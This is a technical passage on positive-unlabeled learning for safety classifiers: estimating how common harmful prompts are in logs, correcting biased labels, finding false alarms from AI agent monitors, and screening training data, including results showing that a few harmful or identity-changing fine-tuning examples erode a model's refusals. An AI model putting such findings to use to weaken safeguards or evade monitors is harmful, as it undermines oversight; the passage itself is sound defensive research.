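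Penalized divergences rule out such solutions. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and the penalized version becomes infinite if, in any region, the predicted harmful prompts outnumber all the prompts in the pool. Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues developed this method, and Zhang and colleagues recommend a variant that has a closed-form solution and does not require estimating either density. For the three kinds of prompt, the penalty limits θ to 1%, the correct answer. It would not help if there were no pure region. Without the explicit requests, the lowest limit would come from the ambiguous ones, at 2.6% ÷ 60% = 4.3%.

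Real prompts do not come sorted into three kinds, so later methods use a classifier's scores to find the purest group. *Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024) estimates the ratio between the pool's density and the labeled prompts' density at each point. Garg and colleagues' method, Best Bin Estimation, compares the shares that score above a threshold:

(share of pool above threshold) ÷ (share of labeled prompts above threshold) = π + (1 − π) · q₋/q₊.

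Here q₊ and q₋ are the shares of harmful and harmless prompts that score above the threshold. The second term is the bias from overlap, and it is zero if no harmless prompt scores that high.

The classifier from the previous section, which caught 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, flags 2.78% of a pool in which π is 1%. Dividing 2.78% by 80% gives an estimate of 3.5% for π. A stricter threshold that catches 40% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 10,000 gives 1.02%. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the estimate would be 1.25%. Because 99% of the pool is harmless, the estimate is accurate only if the flagged group contains very few harmless prompts.

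A very strict threshold leaves few prompts to count, so Best Bin Estimation picks the threshold with the lowest upper confidence limit rather than the lowest ratio. Suppose the developer holds out 600 labeled prompts and 200,000 from the pool. Garg and colleagues' bound, which covers all thresholds at once, then allows an error of about one percentage point at the stricter threshold, which is as large as π itself. The bound is pessimistic, since ordinary sampling error for a threshold fixed in advance would be about 0.12 points. Bias is the greater concern, and it can also make the estimate too low if the labeled prompts are unrepresentative. In the previous section's example, where blatant requests were over-represented among the labels, a group of blatant requests with no harmless prompts mixed in gives an estimate of 0.56%.

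Garg and colleagues also combine estimation with training in an algorithm called (TED)ⁿ. It estimates π, discards that share of the pool, starting with the highest scores, trains for another round with the rest as negatives, and repeats. This removes many of the hidden positives that the network would otherwise memorize. On the photographs, its error was 2.6 points, compared with 9.1 for Best Bin Estimation alone. On film reviews, with a pretrained language model, its error was 0.8 points, compared with at least 7 for Elkan-Noto. But with a simpler network on the same photographs, its error was 22.5 points, worse than Best Bin Estimation alone.

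All the errors in their tables come from pools that were half positive. An error of 0.8 percentage points is small when the prevalence is 50%, but it would be most of the total at a prevalence of 1%, and the tables do not show whether errors shrink in proportion to prevalence. Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the method. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), for example, uses Best Bin Estimation to supply the prevalence that its form of preference training needs. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) considers two unlabeled collections with different shares of positives and no labeled examples, which might describe logs from two products.

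### What a wrong π does to the classifier

The simplified PU risk in the previous section gives the labeled prompts a total weight of 2π. If the developer uses an assumed value π̂ instead, it follows from the formula that the ideal classifier flags a prompt when its probability of being harmful exceeds

π / (2π̂).

If the developer assumes the correct share of harmful requests, the threshold for flagging a prompt is 50%. If the true share is 1% and the developer assumes 4%, the threshold falls to 12.5%, and the classifier flags many more borderline harmless prompts. If the developer assumes 0.5%, the threshold rises to 100%, and for any lower assumed share the ideal classifier flags nothing. This is why guesses that are too low do more damage, and why the guarantee from Mansouri and Ben-David requires an assumed share of at least half the true one.

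Putting an extra weight w on missed harm changes the threshold to π / (π̂(1 + w)). At w = 99, assuming that 0.4% of requests are harmful when the true share is 1% raises the threshold only from 1% to 2.5%. The assumed prior and the weight affect the ideal classifier only through the product π̂(1 + w), so a developer can undo much of the error by later adjusting the threshold using verified prompts.

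In experiments, classifiers have tolerated fairly large errors in the prior. Zavitsanos and Paliouras tested their method with priors from a quarter of the true value to four times the true value, with only a quarter of the positives labeled. Performance was best at the true value and generally remained good at other values, with the largest losses when the prior was far too low. *Robust and Efficient Imbalanced Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Self-supervision* (2022) varied the prior from a tenth of the true value to ten times the true value on photographs, and its method also remained stable. But both experiments scored how well the classifier ranked items, and a ranking can stay the same while the threshold moves. *ESA* (2024) measured accuracy instead, on images of handwritten characters, and found that classifiers worked well with priors between 0.75 and 2.5 times the true value.

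Pretrained features seem to make classifiers less sensitive to errors in the prior. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020), wrong priors reduced performance less on newsgroup posts and photographs than on handwritten digits, which the paper attributes to the richer features that transfer learning provides. A harm classifier built on a language model would have the same advantage. However, results in *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) generally got worse as the error in the prior grew.

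*Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior* (2018) criticizes the usual practice of estimating π before training the classifier, because the training step then treats the estimate as exact. It proposes alternating between the two steps instead. A simpler precaution is to train one classifier at each end of a plausible range for π and see which prompts the two label differently.

### Borrowing a rate from other traffic

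The 1% in the running example is an assumption, and so are the ratios that Fang and colleagues tested. They built each mixture from benchmark datasets, keeping all the benign prompts and cutting the malicious ones to the chosen share. Their detector's ranking score was 0.92 when 0.5% of the prompts were malicious and 0.88 at 0.1%, where the mixture contained a single malicious prompt, so a detector can apparently work when malicious prompts are very rare.

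A developer could also take a rate from another company's product or a public chat log, but that rate depends heavily on the counting method. Many logs are too large to read, so the obvious method is an automatic filter. A filter with the original Llama Guard's error rates from the benchmark described earlier would flag 5.6% of traffic if π were 0.1%, 6.0% if π were 1%, and 8.2% if π were 5%. A developer could therefore infer little about π from a reported rate of 6% without knowing the false-flag rate very precisely.

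The developer's 3,000 verified harmless prompts allow a correction:

π = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate).

For the classifier that catches 80% and wrongly flags 2%, this gives (0.0278 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78 = 1%. But if the 2% comes from 60 false flags among 3,000 prompts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 2.6%, and π could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.6%. The correction also assumes that the 3,000 prompts resemble harmless traffic in general.

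The estimated rate also depends on the unit counted. If 1% of messages are harmful and they are spread at random, 9.6% of ten-message conversations contain at least one, but only 1% do if the harmful messages are concentrated in conversations that contain nothing else. The rate per user can differ from both the message and conversation rates.

The rate of harmful requests also depends on the policy, since a definition as broad as CoCoNot's includes many requests that raise no safety concerns. It depends on the product as well, because a coding assistant and a companion app attract different requests. A provider that blocks prompts before logging them will have fewer harmful requests in its logs than one that does not.

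Recent periods can look safer than they are because harm takes time to discover. Zavitsanos and Paliouras describe this for misstatements in company accounts, which affect about 1% of the annual reports in their data. In their simulation of what an auditor would have known when testing on reports from 2003, only 50% of the misstatements from 2002 had been discovered, compared with 80% of those from 2000. A monthly count of confirmed harmful prompts could show a similar decline even if users' behavior had not changed.

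### Reading a random sample

The most reliable way to estimate π is to draw log entries at random, have reviewers judge each one under the current policy, and compute a confidence interval for the harmful share. This requires no pure region, no representative set of labeled positives and no classifier. If the true rate is 1% and reviewers find exactly the expected number of harmful entries, the 95% intervals (by Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula for rare events) are as follows:

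| Entries read | Harmful entries found | 95% interval for π |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.54% to 1.83% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.70% to 1.42% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.82% to 1.21% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 0.91% to 1.10% |

Reviewers have to read about four times as many entries to halve the width of the interval. For the classifier, 3,000 entries are probably enough, since an error of 40% is well within the tolerable range in the experiments above. Reading 1,000 would be enough to distinguish 1% from 5%. If reviewers find no harmful entries, the upper limit on π is roughly 3 divided by the number they read, so 300 clean entries only show that π is probably below 1%.

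The developer may already have this estimate. If reviewers found the 3,000 verified harmless prompts by reading log entries at random, they would have rejected about 30 harmful ones, and the developer has the estimate if they kept count.

Even an inaccurate classifier can make the reading more efficient. Suppose the classifier flags 27,800 log entries and leaves 972,200 unflagged, and reviewers read 1,000 entries at random from the first group and 2,000 from the second. Multiplying each group's harmful share by its size and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the total, however poor the classifier is. If the classifier flags 80% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, the margin of error would be about 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for a simple random sample of 3,000. Matching that precision with a simple random sample would take about 8,800 entries. Reviewers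 still need to sample the unflagged group because it contains 2,000 of the harmful prompts. They would expect to find only about four of these, so the margin is approximate.

When only 1% of entries are harmful, reviewers' mistakes matter more than in a balanced dataset. If reviewers miss one harmful entry in ten and wrongly mark one harmless entry in 200, the measured rate is 1.4%. A second reviewer should therefore check every entry marked harmful and a random sample of the rest. Few entries are marked harmful, so checking them all takes little time.

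The developer can then use the whole interval in later steps. With 3,000 entries read, the interval for π is 0.7% to 1.4%, or 7,000 to 14,000 harmful prompts in the pool. The upper end is the safer value for training the classifier. Best Bin Estimation is still useful as a check. A result well above the interval suggests that the classes overlap, and one well below it suggests that the testers' prompts are not representative.

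The estimate also goes out of date. Reviewers can judge the same sample again if the policy changes, but they need a new sample if the traffic changes. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) describes one method for updating π in the meantime. It estimates the share of positives in a new population from that population's unlabeled data, together with labeled positives and unlabeled data from the old one. The method is designed for a change in how common harmful requests are, so reviewers would still need to read new requests if a new kind of attack appeared.

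## Correcting for which harmful requests get labeled

A random sample of the logs can show how common harmful requests are, but it contains too few of them to train a classifier. The classifier has to learn mainly from the unrepresentative labels that testers, filters and users supply. A developer who knows something about how likely each kind of harmful request is to be labeled can correct for this bias, except for kinds that are never labeled.

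### What testers and filters tend to find

The clearest evidence of a difference concerns wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful prompts, and found that openly alarming expressions were unusually frequent. Some name the crime outright ("commit identity theft"), and others ask for "step-by-step instructions". The paper argues that even unskilled criminals rarely write like this. That is plausible, but estimating labeling propensities from this finding would require counting the same phrases in a random sample of harmful requests from real traffic.

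The origin of a dataset partly explains its wording. According to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of filters, AdvBench's creators generated its prompts with an uncensored language model. ToxicChat contains queries that real users typed into a public chatbot demo. Classifiers trained on these two datasets learn different concepts of harm.

Labels also cluster in testers' own languages and in familiar categories of harm, but filters cause a more serious problem. A filter with a fixed threshold flags a given text either every time or never. If reviewers read only flagged prompts, the harmful requests that the filter misses have no chance of being labeled, so their propensity is zero. At the original Llama Guard's catch rate of 59%, 41% of harmful requests would have zero propensity.

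### An example with two kinds of request

Suppose 60% of harmful requests are blatant and 40% are subtle, and reviewers label half of the blatant ones but only one in twenty of the subtle ones. The million log entries then contain:

| Kind | Harmful requests | Labeled | Still unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Subtle | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,200 | 6,800 |

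Subtle requests make up 40% of all harmful requests, but only about 6% of the labeled ones and 56% of those that reviewers have yet to find. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) states the general rule that a kind's share of the labels is its share of all positives multiplied by e(x)/c, where e(x) is the chance that a positive of that kind gets labeled and c is the average chance across all positives. Here e(x) is 0.05 for subtle requests and c is 0.32, so their share of the labels is 40% × 0.05/0.32 = 6.25%.

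This imbalance distorts the Elkan-Noto estimate, which divides the number of labels by a classifier's average output on held-out labeled prompts. An ideal classifier that can tell the two kinds apart outputs 0.5 for blatant requests and 0.05 for subtle ones. The average over labeled prompts is 0.47, because nearly all of them are blatant. The estimate is therefore about 6,780 harmful requests, or 0.68 of the true number. If the harmful and harmless classes do not overlap, the general factor is

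c² / E₊[e(x)²],

which is 1 only when every harmful request has the same propensity.

Best Bin Estimation has nearly the same error. The blatant requests are 0.6% of the pool and 94% of the labels, so its estimate of π is 0.64%. Both methods' estimates are about a third too low, so their close agreement is not evidence that either is right. Overlap between the classes raises both estimates, which can cancel this error and make a result look correct.

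Even the correct π would not fix the classifier. Under SCAR, the developer estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful by dividing the probability that it is labeled by c. A subtle request that is certainly harmful has a labeling probability of 0.05, so it scores 0.05/0.32, or about 0.16. A blatantly worded prompt that is harmless nine times out of ten, perhaps because novelists often send it, also has a labeling probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so any threshold that flags the first prompt also flags the second.

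### Weighting labels by their propensity

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) replaces SCAR with a weaker assumption, "selected at random" (SAR), under which the propensity may vary with an item's features. A labeled prompt with propensity e stands for 1/e harmful prompts on average, of which 1/e − 1 have no label. Each blatant label therefore counts as 2 prompts and each subtle label as 20. The total is 3,000 × 2 + 200 × 20 = 10,000, the correct number.

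The same weights correct the classifier's risk. For a pool of n prompts, the estimate is

(1/n) · { Σ over labeled [ (1/e)·loss(harmful) + (1 − 1/e)·loss(harmless) ] + Σ over unlabeled loss(harmless) }.

The coefficient 1 − 1/e is negative. For a labeled subtle request it is −19, so the 200 labeled subtle requests together subtract 3,800 penalties. This offsets the penalties the classifier receives for flagging the 3,800 subtle requests still in the pool. If every harmful prompt has the same propensity, the formula reduces to the ordinary PU risk.

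With correct propensities, this estimate is unbiased, but it can be noisy because the 200 subtle labels carry 40% of the total weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 3,200 labels give about as much precision as 1,090 equally weighted ones. Bekker and colleagues give an error bound that does not depend on the propensities, but it seems too optimistic. A single label with a propensity of 0.05 can change the sum by 20 times the largest possible loss, while their proof allows for a change no larger than that loss.

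If the developer uses an estimated propensity ê instead of the true e, the error in the risk is

(1/n) · Σ over harmful prompts (1 − e/ê) · [loss(harmful) − loss(harmless)].

Harmless prompts do not appear in this formula, so the propensities only have to be accurate for harmful ones. Underestimating a propensity causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true propensity of subtle requests is 0.05, their 200 labels should count as 4,000 requests. They count as 2,000 if the developer estimates the propensity at 0.1, and as 8,000 if the developer estimates it at 0.025.

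### Finding the propensities

Sometimes the propensities follow from the labeling procedure. Bekker and Davis give the example of a hospital with a fixed protocol for testing patients. If reviewers read a random 20% of English traffic and 1% of Wolof traffic, the propensity is 0.2 for harmful English requests and 0.01 for harmful Wolof requests, each multiplied by the chance that a reviewer recognizes the request as harmful.

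Otherwise, the developer has to estimate the propensities, which requires a further assumption, because the labels alone do not show whether an unlabeled prompt is harmless or overlooked. Bekker and Davis therefore assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features, and that the developer knows which ones. If the only such feature is language, the developer can split the data by language and treat each part as SCAR. Each part must still have some region that contains only positives. In their example of sorting web pages, any page with a "buy" button is commercial, regardless of which tags the labeler saw.

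Language may satisfy this condition, because some requests violate a policy in any language. Subtle wording is less likely to satisfy it. An innocent person could have sent the same text as many subtle requests, so the subtle group may have no region that contains only harmful prompts. The condition is therefore least plausible for the requests whose labeling most needs correction.

Splitting also becomes impractical when many features affect labeling. Bekker and colleagues instead train a harm classifier and a propensity model together, in a procedure called SAR-EM. With f for the classifier's current probability of harm and e for the current propensity, the probability that an unlabeled prompt is harmful is

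f(1 − e) / (1 − fe).

Suppose f is 0.5. If the prompt is blatant (e = 0.5), the missing label lowers the probability of harm to 0.33. If it is subtle (e = 0.05), the probability falls only to 0.49, because reviewers would probably have missed the prompt even if it were harmful. The procedure retrains both models on these probabilities and repeats until the estimates stop changing. One false solution, in which the propensity is always 1 and the classifier predicts labels instead of harm, fits the data perfectly. To avoid it, the version in Bekker and Davis lowers the estimated propensities slightly in every round.

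In tests on eight datasets, SAR-EM ranked significantly better than two methods that assume SCAR, and better than treating every unlabeled item as negative. The SCAR methods sometimes did worse than making no correction. They are designed to label the right number of items positive, so when they label the wrong region positive, they add false positives without finding the missing ones. But the test conditions favored SAR-EM. The researchers specified which features affected labeling, and propensities ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so the lowest was still four times that of the subtle requests in the example. For overlapping classes, Bekker and colleagues recommend a final round of training with the propensity-weighted risk.

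*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses inverse propensity weighting, a method from causal inference, but rescales the weights to sum to 1 before multiplying by π. As a result, only the ratios between propensities matter. A developer who knows that blatant requests are ten times as likely to be labeled as other harmful requests can give the blatant ones a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 10, and estimate π from a random sample. This is convenient for red-team prompts, which were never in the logs and so have no labeling probability in the ordinary sense.

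When the ratios are unknown, PUe trains a network to distinguish labeled items from unlabeled ones, with a penalty that keeps the sum of its outputs close to the number of labels. But the probability that a prompt is labeled is its propensity e(x) multiplied by the probability that it is harmful, so the network recovers the propensity only for prompts that are certain to be harmful. Suppose a question about doses has a propensity of 0.05 and is harmful one time in five. An ideal network would output 0.01, and a labeled copy of the question would get five times the correct weight before rescaling.

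Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, with four types of vehicle as positives. When the four types received 72%, 15%, 10% and 3% of the 1,000 labels, the correction raised the accuracy of one existing method from 84.5% to 87.0%. It made almost no difference when the labels were spread evenly. With 86% of the labels on one type and 2% on the rarest, the gain was 1.4 points, which the researchers attribute to too few labels for the rare types. Vehicles made up 40% of the photographs, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when only 1% of items are positive.

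### When the harmful requests themselves change

Propensity weighting can make a rare kind of labeled request count for more, but it needs at least some labeled examples of that kind. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd address the harder case where the positives the classifier must find may be entirely different from the labeled ones. A developer would face this case if reviewers had labeled last year's logs and attackers had since changed their methods.

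Their approach needs two unlabeled pools, here last year's logs and this month's, and the share of harmful requests in each must be known. It assumes that the labeled prompts are representative of last year's harmful requests and that harmless requests have the same distribution in both pools. The first step is ordinary PU learning on last year's data, which estimates the probability that each old log entry is harmless. Weighting the entries by these probabilities turns the old logs into a substitute for a verified harmless set. The second step trains a new classifier on this set and this month's logs, using the PU formula with the classes reversed, so that whatever the harmless set doesn't explain in the new logs is treated as harmful.

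In one experiment, the labeled positives were cats and dogs, and the classifier had to pick out planes and cars from deer and horses. The two-step method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 47.5% for the non-negative PU estimator. When the positives had not changed, the non-negative PU estimator was slightly better.

A test on email spam is closer to the developer's problem, because spammers adapt to filters. Hammoudeh and Lowd used labeled spam from 2005 to classify email from 2007. When 40% or 50% of the older email was spam, the two-step method's error rate was about 25%, compared with about 41% for the non-negative estimator. The two-step method helped even though the legitimate email had also changed between the two collections, which violated its main assumption. A classifier trained on labeled 2007 email did far better, with an error rate of 0.6%.

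The assumption about harmless traffic is much more fragile when harm is rare. If a new kind of harmless request made up 2% of this month's logs, perhaps because of an exam season or a new product feature, they would outnumber the harmful requests two to one, and the method could not tell the two apart. If both classes can change in any way, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

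A developer with verified harmless prompts from a random sample of this month's logs could skip the first step, but would need much more data for the same error bound. Reversing the classes in the bound from Niu and colleagues gives about 0.037K for 3,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.0014K for PU learning with 3,000 representative harmful prompts. The harmless class is 99% of the pool, so a small error in estimating it can be as large as the entire harmful class.

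### Harm that nobody labels

If a kind of request has a propensity of zero, meaning it is never labeled even when it is harmful, the PU data are the same whether all or none of these requests are harmful. Propensity weighting cannot help because there are no labeled examples of that kind to weight, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

Training can make the problem worse because it penalizes the classifier for flagging the unlabeled harmful requests that remain in the pool, and no labeled examples of the same kind offset that penalty. A classifier built on a pretrained language model may still recognize some of these requests, since the model may have learned that a Wolof request and its English translation mean the same thing. This depends on the model's features, and the developer can check it only with new labels.

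Reading random log entries can find such requests if they are not too rare. If a kind of request appears 1,000 times in the million entries, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it appears only 100 times, the chance is 26%, and reaching 95% would take a sample of about 30,000. For very rare kinds, asking testers to write prompts in the languages and categories with few labels is more efficient, but someone has to suspect that the gap exists.

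### Finding false alarms from AI agents

Yan and colleagues studied agent monitors, treating safe behavior as the positive class and looking for the safe records that the monitor had flagged. The propensity is zero for all of these records, and the study shows what researchers can do in that case. A developer who relies on a filter has the same problem in reverse, because the filter flagged the harmful prompts that are labeled and let through the ones that are missing.

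Of 510 alarms, 239 concerned safe behavior. The share of alarms that were false in this way ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across four combinations of monitor and dataset.

Yan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the verified-safe records from the alarms. The boundary it learned separates records the monitor accepts from records the monitor flags, rather than safe records from unsafe ones. They then shifted the internal representations of the safe records toward this boundary, so that they resembled behavior the monitor had almost flagged. They also reduced the training penalty on alarms that looked likely to be false. Finally, they combined the rankings of several models and refined the result using similarities between records.

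This method had an average precision of 0.644, compared with 0.592 for the best existing PU method and 0.534 for the monitors' own scores. A random order would score about 0.49. If reviewers could check 5% of the alarms, this method would find 33.3% more false alarms than the best existing PU method, which would find 17. SAR-EM, with propensities based on the monitor's decision, scored only 0.541 and found 12 false alarms, no more than the monitors' own ranking. This is unsurprising, because weighting records from one side of the monitor's boundary cannot supply examples from the other side.

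Correcting for selection accounts for only part of the gain. The basic version of the new model already scored 0.584. Adapting the safe records and protecting likely false alarms added 0.019, combining the rankings added 0.016, and the final refinement added 0.025. Yan and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, asking a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge each record directly. It found 18 false alarms at the 5% budget, one more than the best existing PU method. A stronger model might narrow the remaining gap.

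Average precision also rose with more labels, from 0.593 with 10 verified-safe records per setting to 0.665 with 80. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, 638 of them false, the method found 94 false alarms at the 5% budget, compared with 66 for the best existing single model. More than half of the roughly 200 alarms at the top of the list were genuine, so a person would have to check each one before dismissing it.

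### Learning from clicks and copies

User behavior is another source of incomplete and biased labels. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this behavior to train a reward model. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce better ones. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or had no reason to copy it. People often copy factual answers but rarely casual conversation, so the propensity varies with the type of answer.

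Their method, ImplicitRM, divides answers into four groups:

| Group | User likes the answer | User is inclined to give feedback | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No copy |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No copy |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No copy |

Only the first group is visible in the log. ImplicitRM trains one model to predict whether users like an answer and another to predict whether they are inclined to give feedback. It uses both to estimate how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each of the other three groups. Its formula for the probability of "positive and passive" is the same as SAR-EM's for an unlabeled positive, apart from a small constant for numerical stability. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are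 correct. The main difficulty remains, because the data alone do not determine those probabilities.

The experiments used simulated feedback instead of real clicks. The researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings, split the answers into positive and negative at the median rating, and then hid some of the positive labels. PKU-SafeRLHF rates answers by severity of harm, so its positive class was the safer answers. ImplicitRM achieved an R² of 0.787 on the true labels, compared with 0.554 for treating every uncopied answer as negative, 0.647 for the non-negative PU estimator and 0.754 for the best alternative.

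The researchers then used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. A language model judged 92.6% of the answers on HarmBench safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% with the simplest reward model and 90.6% with the best alternative. The judge counted every refusal as safe, and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the results don't measure whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

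These results are weak evidence that ImplicitRM corrects biased feedback, because every positive answer in the simulation had the same chance of a label, as SCAR assumes. Whether a simulated user gave feedback depended only on whether the answer was positive, and the researchers adjusted the number of visible positives at random. Removing either the propensity model or the allowance for hidden positives lowered the R² to between 0.64 and 0.69, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which removal produced which result.

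Using real clicks for safety has a more basic problem. The simulation assumed users would copy only the safer answers, but someone who asks for a dangerous recipe and gets it may well copy it. Copying shows the answer was useful to the person who asked, which for a harmful request may be the opposite of what the developer wants the model to learn.

### Recording where labels come from

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by recording how it obtained each label. The record should include the prompt's source (a tester, a filter, a user report or a random sample), its language, its date and the policy that reviewers applied. For prompts from testers, it should also include the categories the testers were asked to cover, and for prompts from filters, the filter's version and threshold.

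Reviewers should also record the prompts they read and judged harmless. Bekker and Davis describe doctors who test both healthy and ill patients but store only the positive results. There, the propensity is the chance that a patient was tested multiplied by the chance that a positive result was stored. The developer can calculate the equivalent for log review only if it knows how many entries reviewers read in each language or category. Recording the harmless verdicts provides these counts and a set of verified negatives.

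Some labels should come from prompts chosen at random. In the two-kinds example, reviewers who read 3,000 random entries would find about 18 blatant and 12 subtle harmful requests. With those counts, the 95% interval for the subtle share of harmful requests runs from about 25% to 58%, which is enough to show that a collection with 6% subtle requests is unrepresentative. Reviewers could also estimate from the interval that each subtle label should count for roughly 5 to 20 times as much as a blatant one. The true ratio is 10.

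Reviewers can read flagged and unflagged entries at different rates, as long as the developer knows those rates. Under the earlier plan of reading 1,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged entries, the propensities are 0.036 and 0.002, respectively, if reviewers recognize every harmful request they read. Each harmful request they find therefore counts as about 28 if it was flagged and 486 if it was not. Reviewers find only a handful in the unflagged group, so the estimate there is very noisy. If it is too imprecise, the developer can shift some of the reading to unflagged entries, starting with those the classifier came closest to flagging.

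## Finding harmful examples hidden in general training data

The developer can now screen the million log entries before using them as general data. If the entries are not screened and all have helpful answers, the 10,000 harmful prompts hidden among them outnumber the 3,000 refusal examples.

### What an ideal imitator learns

SFT pushes the model to reproduce the recorded answers as often as they occur. Suppose the model cannot distinguish the harmful prompts that testers wrote from those hidden in the pool, and refuses both with probability r. The part of the training loss that depends on r is

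−3,000 · log r − 10,000 · log(1 − r),

which is lowest at r = 3,000/13,000, or 23%. This is also the label frequency c of the two collections combined, the number that the Elkan-Noto method estimates. A language model trained on unscreened data learns it as a refusal rate. The parallel follows from the loss functions and is not an experimental finding.

If a screen leaves h harmful prompts in the pool, the refusal rate becomes 3,000/(3,000 + h). Screening out 90% of the hidden prompts leaves 1,000 and raises the rate to 75%. Screening out 99% leaves 100 and raises it to 97%.

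A screen with a false-positive rate of 1% also discards 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless prompts. This is a small loss by volume, but many of the discarded prompts are probably borderline ones, which help to prevent over-refusal.

The model can also have barely learned to refuse one kind of request without the average showing it. Suppose that 40% of harmful requests are subtle, as in the earlier example, but only 200 of the 3,000 refusal examples are. A screen that catches 99% of the 6,000 blatant prompts and 76.5% of the 4,000 subtle ones catches 90% overall, leaving 60 blatant and 940 subtle prompts. An ideal imitator that can tell the two kinds apart then refuses 98% of blatant requests but only 18% of subtle ones.

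### When the damage is smaller

The calculation assumes that every hidden harmful prompt has a compliant answer, but logs often include a deployed model's answers, which may be refusals. If that model refused 80% of the hidden harmful prompts, the training set contains 11,000 refusals and 2,000 compliant answers to harmful prompts, and the ideal imitator refuses 85% of harmful prompts without any screening.

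In that case, the developer should look at the answer before discarding the prompt. A screen that removes 90% of harmful prompts regardless of the answer leaves 3,800 refusals and 200 compliant answers, a refusal rate of 95%. If the screen removes only prompts with compliant answers, and still catches 90% of them, all 11,000 refusals remain and the refusal rate rises to 98%.

Real models also generalize from one harmful prompt to another. *Llama 2* (2023) reports seeing this early on, during fine-tuning on demonstrations of safe answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) for the estimate that a training set with about 5% refusal examples is often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

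Generalization can help even when the data contain harmful answers. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 base model on 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 user examples at the same time. Some of the user examples paired harmful prompts with harmful answers, and the rest were mathematics problems. When 10%, 30% and 50% of the user examples were harmful, the model's harmful score was 2.0, 4.3 and 15.7 out of 100. A model that perfectly imitated the training data would have complied with 9%, 23% and 33% of harmful prompts, even if all 1,000 safety examples were refusals.

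### Experiments that vary the share of harmful examples

The calculation can also understate the damage. Ham and colleagues got much worse results when they trained on the safety examples first and the user data afterwards. In one version, the first stage contained 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmless examples, and the second contained 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. A model that perfectly imitated all the data would comply with 2% of harmful prompts, but the harmful score was 16.2. With 300 harmful examples, it was 57.3. This is a reason to keep refusal examples in the same stage as the general data, since a later stage can largely undo the effect of an earlier one.

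The kind of harmful example matters as well as the number. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 3.1 model that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned it on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful test prompts that the model answered rose from 4% to 98% when the examples were explicit harmful questions and answers, but only to 16% when they were toxic conversations from red-teaming. In a separate setting, 100 examples that changed the model's described identity, without any openly harmful content, raised the share from 0% to 75%. Increasing the proportion of explicit examples in the data from 10% to 90% made almost no difference, because at 10% the model already answered nearly all the harmful prompts.

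Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, found a more gradual effect. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A moderation model classified 35.2% of the fine-tuned model's answers as harmful when 10% of the pairs were harmful, and 40.9% when 30% were. Even with every pair labeled harmful removed from the 30% mixture, the figure was still 32.0%.

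Wrong labels may explain part of what remained. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) mixed BeaverTails examples into ordinary task data, as 10% of the total, to preserve safety. For Llama 3, the share of harmful answers rose from 6.3% without safety data to 31.6% with BeaverTails. The researchers attribute this to noisy, unverified examples, although they did not vary the amount of noise separately. *DataRx* (2026) also found that adding more of the supposedly safe BeaverTails examples made models less safe, while a small amount of cleaner data from another collection, Aegis, helped considerably.

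Harmless data can weaken refusal too. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 21 fine-tunes of seven chat models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all 21, by a median of 22 percentage points. Most fine-tunes on narrow tasks such as mathematics stayed within a few points of the original model. Screening for harmful prompts cannot prevent this loss. The loss also makes contamination experiments harder to interpret, because runs that differed only in their random seed varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

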